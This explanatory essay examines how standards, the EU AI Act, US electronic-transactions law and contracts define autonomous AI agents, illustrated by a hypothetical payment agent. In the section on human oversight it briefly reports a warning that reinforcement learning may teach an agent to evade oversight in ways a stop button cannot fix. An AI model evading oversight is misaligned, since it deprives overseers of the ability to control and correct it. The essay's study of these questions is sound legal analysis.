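# How contracts, statutes and safety evaluations define autonomous action by AI

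## What "autonomous" can mean and what a definition does

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and use tools to change something outside themselves. An agent might book a trip, edit a company's code or pay its bills. Legislators, public buyers, insurers and safety testers now write rules that can cover these systems, using a few terms such as "autonomous", "agent" and "without human intervention". Whether one of these terms applies to a system can determine whether its maker owes a duty to a regulator or whether an insurer pays for an accident.

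None of these words has a settled meaning. Computer scientists have disagreed about what "agent" means since the 1970s, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents*. People now use it for systems that call a tool, systems that work through a long task alone and systems that change their behaviour over time. Users can be confused too, and in a study that Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

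### Capability, authority and conduct

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers. In testing, the agent could complete a bank transfer of any size. The finance department lets it pay up to €500 without approval, and a clerk must confirm anything larger. The agent once sent €480 to the wrong supplier, and nobody had checked the payment beforehand.

The agent's capability is what it could do in testing. Its authority is what the finance department permits it to do. An operator sets authority through access rights, spending limits and approval rules. The clerk's confirmation is a step approval, meaning that a human confirms an individual action before it takes effect. The agent's conduct is what it did on Tuesday, together with the human decisions that came before each act.

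An agent's capability, authority and conduct can each change without the others. If the finance department raises the agent's payment limit to €5,000 on Wednesday, its authority grows, but its capability and the payment it made on Tuesday stay the same. Developers hold the test results for capability, which they may express as a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Operators hold the permission settings, and logs record conduct, if anyone kept them. A limit in the staff handbook doesn't prevent the agent from paying more if its bank login has no matching cap, so anyone who bases a definition on authority has to choose between the written permission and the technical one.

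*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something a developer can design separately from capability. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it act without user involvement, and grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent with excellent benchmark scores that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy on this scale. The framework is meant for developers, but a developer may not fully determine how autonomous an agent is. If the product allows it, the company in the example could switch off the clerk's approval after buying the agent.

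### Automation, autonomy and agency

Automation means following fixed rules. A standing order that pays the rent on the first of each month is automated because no person intervenes and nothing remains to decide. Autonomy means making decisions and acting on them without human intervention, as when a system reads an invoice, judges whether it matches the order and pays without asking anyone. Agency means pursuing goals. A system told to keep suppliers paid and avoid late fees, and left to work out the steps, has some agency, but it may have little autonomy if it must ask before each step. Lassiter and Bent therefore treat autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions.

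Published definitions set different boundaries for autonomy. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. A thermostat runs alone but doesn't meet this definition, because its decisions come from an explicit controller with a fixed set of goals.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define autonomy much more narrowly. Their standard 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated", and one that operates under outside constraint is "heteronomous", the opposite of autonomous.

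The ISO/IEC standard arranges these ideas as levels of automation. They closely follow the car industry's levels for driving, which *Autonomous Systems* lists as no automation (level 0), driver assistance, partial automation ("hands off"), conditional automation ("eyes off"), high automation ("mind off") and full automation (level 5), where the steering wheel is optional. The standard applies to systems of any kind. It also has a level above full automation, which is the only one it calls autonomy.

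So a system can do its entire job without anyone intervening and still not be autonomous. A 2023 ISO/IEC draft on the controllability of AI systems describes heteronomous systems as ranging from direct control to no external control, which seems inconsistent with defining heteronomy as operating under outside constraint. The same draft defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so one AI system supervising another could apparently count as control. In these terms, the payment agent is automated and heteronomous because it cannot rewrite its own purpose, and the same would be true of nearly all commercial products. ISO/IEC describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of automation", while Recital 12 of the EU AI Act uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy".

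The 2022 definitions are still current. A Slovenian edition, ISO/IEC (2026), reprints them, and ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI is listed for publication in March 2027.

Elsewhere "autonomy" is something a system can have more or less of. In a draft vocabulary for new kinds of aircraft, the British standards body BSI (2024) treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control that covers every aircraft. According to the glossary entry *autonomous systems* from the German research institute bidt, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an unmanned system's autonomy as its ability to sense, plan and act toward goals assigned by a human operator or another system.

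These definitions classify a driverless car differently. Suppose the owner names a destination and the car drives itself there. The car is autonomous under NIST's definition, in which someone else assigns the goal. Under ISO/IEC's it is only automated, because it cannot choose a different purpose for itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also treats the car as not autonomous, but for a different reason. It calls an agent autonomous only when no principal, meaning nobody on whose authority the agent acts, retains authority over its behaviour. An owner who sets the destination and can override the trip retains that authority, so the car counts as "delegated". On this account, it makes no difference where the goals came from. Legal title and the power to shut the machine down do not, by themselves, amount to authority over its behaviour.

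### "Agent" in computing and in law

The word "principal" comes from law, where "agent" has an older meaning. A legal agent is a person or company with authority to act for a principal, as a purchasing manager acts for an employer. The term applies only when this relationship exists. A deal the agent makes within that authority binds the principal.

The computing sense of "agent" needs no such relationship. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, so a program can qualify even if nobody appointed it.

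Companies mix the two senses. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which covers systems where a large language model directs its own processes and tool use. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" suggests that the system acts for a principal. Anthropic's definition concerns what directs the process, and would fit a system that served no one in particular.

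Mixing the legal and technical senses of "agent" can cause trouble in contracts. Many make a party responsible for its "employees and agents", a phrase that drafters wrote with people and firms in mind. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it does not become a company's legal agent just because a vendor calls it an agent.

### The OECD on AI agents and agentic AI

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto dated 13 February 2026, maps existing definitions onto the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to the trade publication PPC Land, all 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Most mention autonomy, but only four mention data or input.

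The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, treats "AI agent" and "agentic AI" as related terms with different meanings. It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals and adapting to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several such agents working together to break down a task, delegate parts of it and keep going over long periods, in less predictable settings and with minimal supervision.

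The OECD's distinction between AI agents and agentic AI may help describe a system's architecture, but it is less useful for assessing potential damage, because it depends mostly on how many agents there are and how long and how freely they run. A lone agent with a company's bank login is not agentic AI in the OECD's sense, while a group of agents that jointly sorts a mailbox for months might be. The industry uses the two terms interchangeably, as PPC Land notes, so a contract that restricts "agentic AI" without defining it could fail to cover a single agent with access to the company's bank account.

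The paper also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. This definition of agency requires more than pursuing a goal. It also changes how the thermostat is classified, because in the OECD's terms a thermostat can operate independently but cannot reason about goals.

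The four levels of "action autonomy" in the paper, as PPC Land reports them, are probably more useful to a drafter:

- No-action autonomy: the system recommends, and only a human decides whether to act.
- Low-action autonomy: the system proposes an action and goes ahead only if a human approves.
- Medium-action autonomy: the system acts unless a human steps in to stop it.
- High-action autonomy: the system acts with no human involvement.

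These levels describe authority, and the payment agent falls under two of them. It has high-action autonomy over a €480 invoice and low-action autonomy over a €600 one. A single grade for the whole product would hide the €500 threshold, the fact an insurer or customer would most need to know.

### Definitions as triggers

Disagreements like these matter little while they stay in glossaries. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, so a company whose product meets one of the definitions in 22989 has no resulting obligations until a law or contract adopts the wording. In a statute, contract, insurance policy or evaluation framework, meeting the definition triggers a duty, an exclusion or a safeguard.

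To analyze a definition of autonomy, we can ask what fact it depends on, who tests that fact, when they test it, and what follows if the system meets the definition. The fact is usually the system's capability, authority or conduct, though drafters often don't specify which. Who tests it and when can matter as much as the wording. A developer assessing a product before its sale has test results but no accidents to examine, while a court assessing the same product two years after a loss has logs and witnesses but may not have a working copy of the model involved.

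Two texts can use the same word and differ on every one of these questions. *Advanced robotics*, a schedule to UK regulations of 2021, gives a robot "the characteristic of autonomy" if it can perform actions independent of human control, even if manual or remote control complements that ability. The regulations are part of the UK's regime for screening company takeovers on national security grounds. By comparison, a hypothetical insurance policy might exclude "loss caused by the autonomous action of a machine" and define such an action as one that no human ordered or confirmed.

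| | UK schedule on advanced robotics | Invented insurance clause |
|---|---|---|
| What fact? | Capability: whether the robot can act independent of human control | Conduct: whether a human ordered or confirmed the act that caused the loss |
| Who tests it? | The buyer of the robotics company, subject to the government's view | The insurer's claims handler, subject to a court's view |
| When? | Before the purchase completes | After the loss |
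| What follows? | The buyer may have to notify the government and wait for clearance | The insurer does not pay |

Suppose a warehouse robot can find its own way around, but a worker was steering it by remote control when it knocked over a rack. The robot has autonomy under the UK schedule because it could have made the trip alone. But the collision was not an autonomous action under the insurance clause, because the worker ordered the movement, so the exclusion does not apply. The insurer could not change that result by producing the takeover filing as proof of the robot's autonomy.

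## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and postpone some duties. Most duties fall on a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, or on a deployer, which uses a system professionally. If a software firm developed the payment agent and sold it to the company that uses it to pay suppliers, the software firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers build into many systems.

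Under the Act, autonomy is part of the definition of an AI system, affects how much human oversight a high-risk system needs, and is one criterion for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Acting autonomously does not make a system high-risk, because that classification depends on what its provider intends it to be used for.

### Autonomy in the definition of an AI system

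Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

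The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain this phrase in paragraphs 14 to 21. They describe a range from systems in which a person performs every task through manual controls to systems that run with no human involvement. Only fully manual systems fail the test. Under paragraph 18, a system that cannot start until a person supplies the input is still independent enough, provided that nobody controls the output by hand or specifies exactly what it will be. A chatbot that answers one question at a time would therefore pass, as would an expert system that only makes recommendations.

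The threshold for autonomy is so low that it excludes almost nothing. Most software that falls outside the definition does so because it does not "infer". Recital 12 leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, so a standing order that pays the rent is not an AI system, even if it runs unattended for years. The definition does cover a spam filter trained on labelled emails, though the filter only sorts mail.

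The definition concerns how a system is designed, so a provider can apply it before selling the system. A customer's permission settings don't matter, so the payment agent is an AI system whether the finance department lets it pay €5,000 on its own or requires a clerk to confirm every payment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, but a court seems unlikely to set the threshold much lower.

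### Whether the definition covers agents

The Act does not define "AI agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider the omission deliberate. They say legislators made the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) technology-neutral so that they wouldn't have to update it each time the architecture changed. In their view, an agent meets every element of that definition. They argue that the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers even an agent that needs confirmation for each action, and that an agent clearly influences its environment when it uses tools.

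In September 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would apply to agents and whether it planned a separate strategy for them. In *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Luca Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that Lagodinsky cited risks from autonomous operation, interactions between systems and misuse. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, replied with "preliminary observations". Bertuzzi reported that Lagodinsky then asked for clarification and warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions.

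Lagodinsky's objection has some basis in the wording, but on the text alone it seems likely to fail for most agents. Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and a bank transfer is not obviously any of these, but the words "such as" make the list open-ended. An agent built on a language model also acts by producing text that other software executes. When the payment agent pays an invoice, it outputs a function call, a structured request to the bank's software, which then makes the transfer. Paragraph 19 of the 2025 guidelines also supports a broad reading, because it connects the autonomy phrase with a system's ability to interact with its external environment.

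The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer published by its AI Act Service Desk, treats agents as covered by the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, not as a separate category. The Commission says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, but declines to be more precise because people use "agent" for different kinds of artefact. It also calls its thinking on agents preliminary. In April 2026, Virkkunen described agents as covered "mainly" by the rules on general-purpose AI systems, along with the transparency rules for generative AI, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*.

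However, meeting the Act's definition of an AI system brings few duties by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. An agent's risk classification may therefore matter more than whether the Act covers it.

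The word "agentic" entered the Act in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added an Annex XIV with codes for types of AI technology. Conformity assessment bodies, which check certain high-risk systems before sale, use these codes to state which systems they are competent to assess. Code AIH 0401 is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The annex does not define agentic AI. Code AIH 0301 already covers systems based on general-purpose AI models, which include most current agents, so it is unclear which agents fall under AIH 0401. The code does not affect a provider's duties, but it could affect which body is qualified to assess the product.

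### High-risk status depends on intended purpose

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

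Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider says it is meant for, including in instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The intended purpose is separate from the system's own objectives. In an example from the 2025 guidelines, a corporate assistant's objective might be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with particular tasks.

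Under the EU AI Act, two agents with the same architecture can have very different obligations. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by what they do and find that a recruitment agent that screens and ranks CVs is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. An accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk unless it also evaluates people's creditworthiness. Removing all of the accounting agent's spending limits would not make it high-risk, and the recruitment agent would remain high-risk even if a manager reread every application.

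The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) develop this approach. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation was extended to 23 July, and the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines, like those from 2025, will not be binding.

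#### Human involvement

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, having a human in the loop does not affect a system's classification under Article 6(2), because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. The European Commission describes human oversight as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also cite it as a reason the system isn't high-risk.

Human involvement may still indirectly help a provider qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a system must meet at least one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve a finished piece of human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment,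 or prepare for an assessment that a person then meaningfully reviews. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider can, for example, cite the human's role to show that the system's task is only preparatory, but under paragraph 71 of the draft guidelines it can't obtain the exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

An agent that scores job applicants remains high-risk even if the vendor adds an approval button. Removing the scoring might change that. DLA Piper lists structuring CV data, detecting duplicates and planning interviews among the tasks that may fall outside the high-risk category, if they do not affect the substance of a decision. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database.

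#### General-purpose systems

An agent that can do almost any office task has no single obvious purpose. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the product's advertisements show it ranking job candidates.

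DLA Piper thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that it may set a high bar for providers. The draft comes closest here to using capability as a test, since a more capable system has more foreseeable uses for its provider to exclude. But a provider can still avoid high-risk status by describing the product more narrowly, without changing it.

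A vendor's descriptions of its system may also determine who owes the duties. Suppose a company buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants. If the vendor's materials left hiring open as a use, the vendor supplied a high-risk system and is its provider. If the vendor clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the company has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25(1). The 2026 amendments then require the original vendor to supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly ruled out any change into a high-risk system, so the company could take on a provider's duties with little of the information it needs to fulfil them. Article 25(4) also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, which may provide some of the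 missing information. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on Article 25.

#### Linked agents

A vendor might try to avoid high-risk status by dividing the work among agents that each perform a modest task. One agent extracts data from CVs, another compares the data with the job description, and a third produces a shortlist. Paragraph 75 of the draft treats the combination as one system if its combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It gives "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" as an example. An exemption that one agent might qualify for alone does not cover the combined system if that system shapes the decision.

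A separable agent, such as a fourth agent that only books interview rooms and feeds nothing into the shortlist, could still qualify for the exemption under paragraph 76. The number of agents does not matter here, though it does in the OECD's distinction between AI agents and agentic AI. The draft is less clear about agents from different vendors that a customer connects itself. The customer has arguably created the high-risk purpose, so Article 25 would again apply.

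#### Products

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for user assistance, efficiency, convenience or automation, with no connection to safety, no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so a maker of AI-driven warehouse robots will find most of its high-risk requirements in the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must supplement that regulation with rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

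### Autonomy and human oversight

Once a system is classified as high-risk, its autonomy affects what the Act requires. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, override or reverse its outputs, and stop it. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A more autonomous system therefore needs stronger oversight, other things being equal, but the Act has no scale for autonomy and sets no level at which a specific measure becomes compulsory.

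Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each step. A provider could let a high-risk agent complete a long series of actions while a person monitors it and can intervene. Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring step approval. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must normally verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

The provider builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This arrangement works less well if the deployer can change how autonomous the system is. Suppose a recruitment agent has an approval screen that the deployer can switch off. Switching it off against the instructions breaches Article 26. If the instructions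 permit both settings, the provider would presumably need oversight measures that are adequate without the screen. "Level of autonomy" in Article 14 seems to cover both what the system can do and what its settings allow, and the provider must judge it before knowing which settings deployers will choose.

More detail should come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the Act. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying risks. They also warn that reinforcement learning (training by reward) may teach an agent to evade oversight, a problem that a stop button won't solve. Gardhouse and colleagues go further and consider the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems intended to run largely without human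 involvement.

### Autonomy as a capability of models

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models come closest to treating autonomy as a danger in itself. They apply to the model an agent runs on, whatever the agent's purpose. All providers of these models have duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have more. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of computation). The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

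The Commission makes that decision using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its ability to learn new tasks, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. According to the Service Desk answer, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This is most likely to matter for a model that performs well as an agent but was trained with less computation than the threshold. A model above the threshold already falls under the presumption, though its provider can try to rebut it. Annex XIII sets no minimum score for autonomy, and its other criteria include the model's size, training data and number of users, so a provider can't calculate in advance whether its model's autonomy will lead to a designation.

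Providers of models with systemic risk can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show how they meet their duties. According to the Service Desk answer, several passages in its Safety and Security chapter concern autonomy and agents. Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities that providers must consider as sources of systemic risk, including operating autonomously (point 5) and long-horizon planning (point 7). Appendix 1.3.3 covers a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools (point 1), the level of human oversight (point 4) and its interactions with other AI systems (point 12).

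The Code thus usefully deals with autonomy twice. Whether a model can work through a long task alone is a matter of capability. How much human oversight it has is closer to a matter of authority, and a provider can change it without retraining the model. But the provider may know little about oversight once other companies have built the model into their own products and set their own permissions. Appendix 3.2, on drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests, is relevant here because a model may accomplish much more with tools.

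Measure 5.1, point 7, of the Code also gives examples of techniques for safe "ecosystems" of AI agents, such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring. The Code does not set out how a provider should implement them. Gardhouse and Oueslati object in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code recognises risks that emerge only when agents interact, but gives no guidance on what mitigation between agents requires or whether model providers are responsible for it. The examples in Measure 5.1 provide a little guidance on mitigation, but do not address whether providers are responsible.

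Following the Code has limited legal effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only compliance with the standards gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Who owes what, and from when

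The Act regulates an agent and its model separately, as Nannini and colleagues emphasise, and different companies may be responsible for each. The table lists the main duties, with the dates from the 2026 amendments.

| Category | Who owes the duties | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | Not to supply or use the system for the practice | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
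| High-risk systems | Providers | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, oversight design, accuracy, cybersecurity, conformity assessment, monitoring after sale | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| High-risk systems | Deployers | Following instructions, assigning overseers, monitoring, keeping logs for at least six months | The same dates |
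| Systems that interact with people or generate content | Mainly providers; deployers for deepfakes and some other uses | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking or disclosing artificial content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for providers' marking duties on systems already on the market |
| All AI systems | Providers and deployers | Supporting AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 |
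| General-purpose AI models | Model providers | Technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Model providers | All of the above, plus evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |

If the software firm built the payment agent on another developer's model, that developer must meet the Act's duties for models. If the agent writes to suppliers directly, the software firm generally has to make sure they know they are dealing with AI. The software firm, as provider, and the company that uses the agent, as deployer, must both take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, so neither has to guarantee any particular level of literacy. The Act sets no limit on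 how much the agent may pay without approval.

The prohibitions apply to every system, including agents that are not high-risk. The Service Desk answer describes the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as especially relevant to agents, whose developers may need to build in safeguards against both practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including the new one on sexual images, none of which depends on whether a system acts alone.

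The amendments also changed who supervises some agents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole authority to supervise systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the system's provider or another company in its corporate group. It also supervises systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines. The first category has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and some systems from law enforcement authorities and financial institutions. For example, the AI Office supervises an agent that an AI developer builds on its own model and sells, but a national authority normally supervises a nearly identical agent that a start-up builds on the same model. Companies that only deploy either agent remain under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's group.

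A breach of the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies. Breaching the prohibitions can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7%. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders.

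### Serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

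The duty to report an incident applies whether the system acted alone or a person approved the action, because indirect causes count too. An agent could cause the same reportable incident by sending a harmful instruction to a machine or by persuading a technician to send it.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could be awkward to apply to an agent that changes through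 use, because leaving it running might alter the evidence. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities.

Reports normally go to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. Under the 2026 amendments, reports about systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence go to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

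The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The EU did not postpone this duty, but it did postpone the rules in Article 6 that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty seems to apply to no one until 2 December 2027.

Providers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. If an agent used for a purpose outside Annex III causes a serious incident, the model's developer may therefore have to report it even though the company that built the agent has no duty under the Act to do so. The model's developer may not always learn of such incidents, since the logs of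 what the agent did may belong to its customer.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Before a high-risk system is sold, its provider must show in an assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment if someone later makes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system can keep learning without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

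Agents can change without anyone releasing a new version. Nannini and colleagues note that agents can accumulate memory in use and adjust their plans in response to results. A recruitment agent, for example, might gradually start to favour applicants who resemble those whom managers accepted in the past. Such a change may fall within the original assessment if the provider anticipated this kind of adaptation and set limits on it, but otherwise it may be a substantial modification. To know which applies, the provider must be able to trace what changed and compare it with what it assessed.

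Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This conclusion does not cover agents outside the high-risk category, or high-risk agents whose changes the provider can trace. It is a legal argument based on the Act and on draft standards, not on product testing. But I find it hard to refute for the agents it does cover, because a provider that can't tell how its system has changed can hardly demonstrate that the system still complies.

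A recommended first step is for providers to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory would show what the agent can reach, but a provider would also need logs to see how the agent's choices had changed. Harmonised standards could eventually make the task clearer, but the European Parliament's timeline lists only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, as published by October 2026, and the rest as still in development.

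The postponement gives providers of Annex III agents until 2 December 2027 to solve the problem, and some may have longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system that was on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also protected. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other agents, continued protection could depend largely on whether drift counts as a change of design. The amending regulation refers to changes in the system's design, which suggests that a provider who replaces the underlying model might lose the protection, while one whose agent has only accumulated two years of memory might keep it.

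## Other statutes that turn on the absence of a human

The EU AI Act mostly classifies systems by their purpose, so adding a human approval step does not usually change the classification. Other laws depend more directly on whether a person took part in an act. Contract statutes uphold deals that machines make without human review, while EU data protection law restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing. Two California laws have been in force since 1 January 2026. One covers catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and the other stops defendants from blaming harm on an autonomous AI. A person's approval can decide the outcome under only some of these laws.

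### Contracts that no one reviewed

A contract needs two parties who mean to agree to it. If a company's software places an order at night, the company might argue that nobody there meant to buy anything. Legislators dealt with this argument long before AI agents could make purchases.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model text that nearly every US state has enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". Illinois's *815 ILCS 333/2* repeats the definition word for word. The federal version, *15 U.S.C. § 7006*, adds that the review must be missing "at the time of the action or response", so a manager's approval of the software's settings a month earlier doesn't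 count as review.

Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. According to the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from how people programmed and used the machines. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comments, a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which is described as the person's tool.

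Suppose the company with the payment agent also lets it buy office furniture, and the agent orders 1,000 chairs from a supplier's website when the office needed 100. The order binds the company as its own act, unless the law of mistake offers a way out. If a clerk had glanced at the order and clicked "approve", it would also bind the company, as any authorised employee's purchase would. The transaction might still be "automated" under UETA despite the clerk's approval, because the definition requires only that no individual reviews one or both parties' acts "in the ordinary course", and the supplier's website is unattended.

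Under section 10, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the order if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The customer must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The customer loses this right if the seller adds a screen where the customer must click to confirm the order.

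The right covers only human errors. When software turns 100 into 1,000, the parties have to rely on any error-checking procedure they agreed on, their contract and the general law of mistake. Section 10 therefore protects a person who makes a mistake on a website better than a company whose software agent makes the same mistake.

UETA also excludes transactions governed by most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including its articles on cheques and electronic funds transfers. It therefore covers the order for the chairs but not the bank transfer that pays for them.

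The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the 1999 text on the assumption that an electronic agent can act only within its preset programming. But it thought it conceivable that agents would come to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" during the Act's useful life. The Act's comments leave courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

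#### The UNCITRAL Model Law

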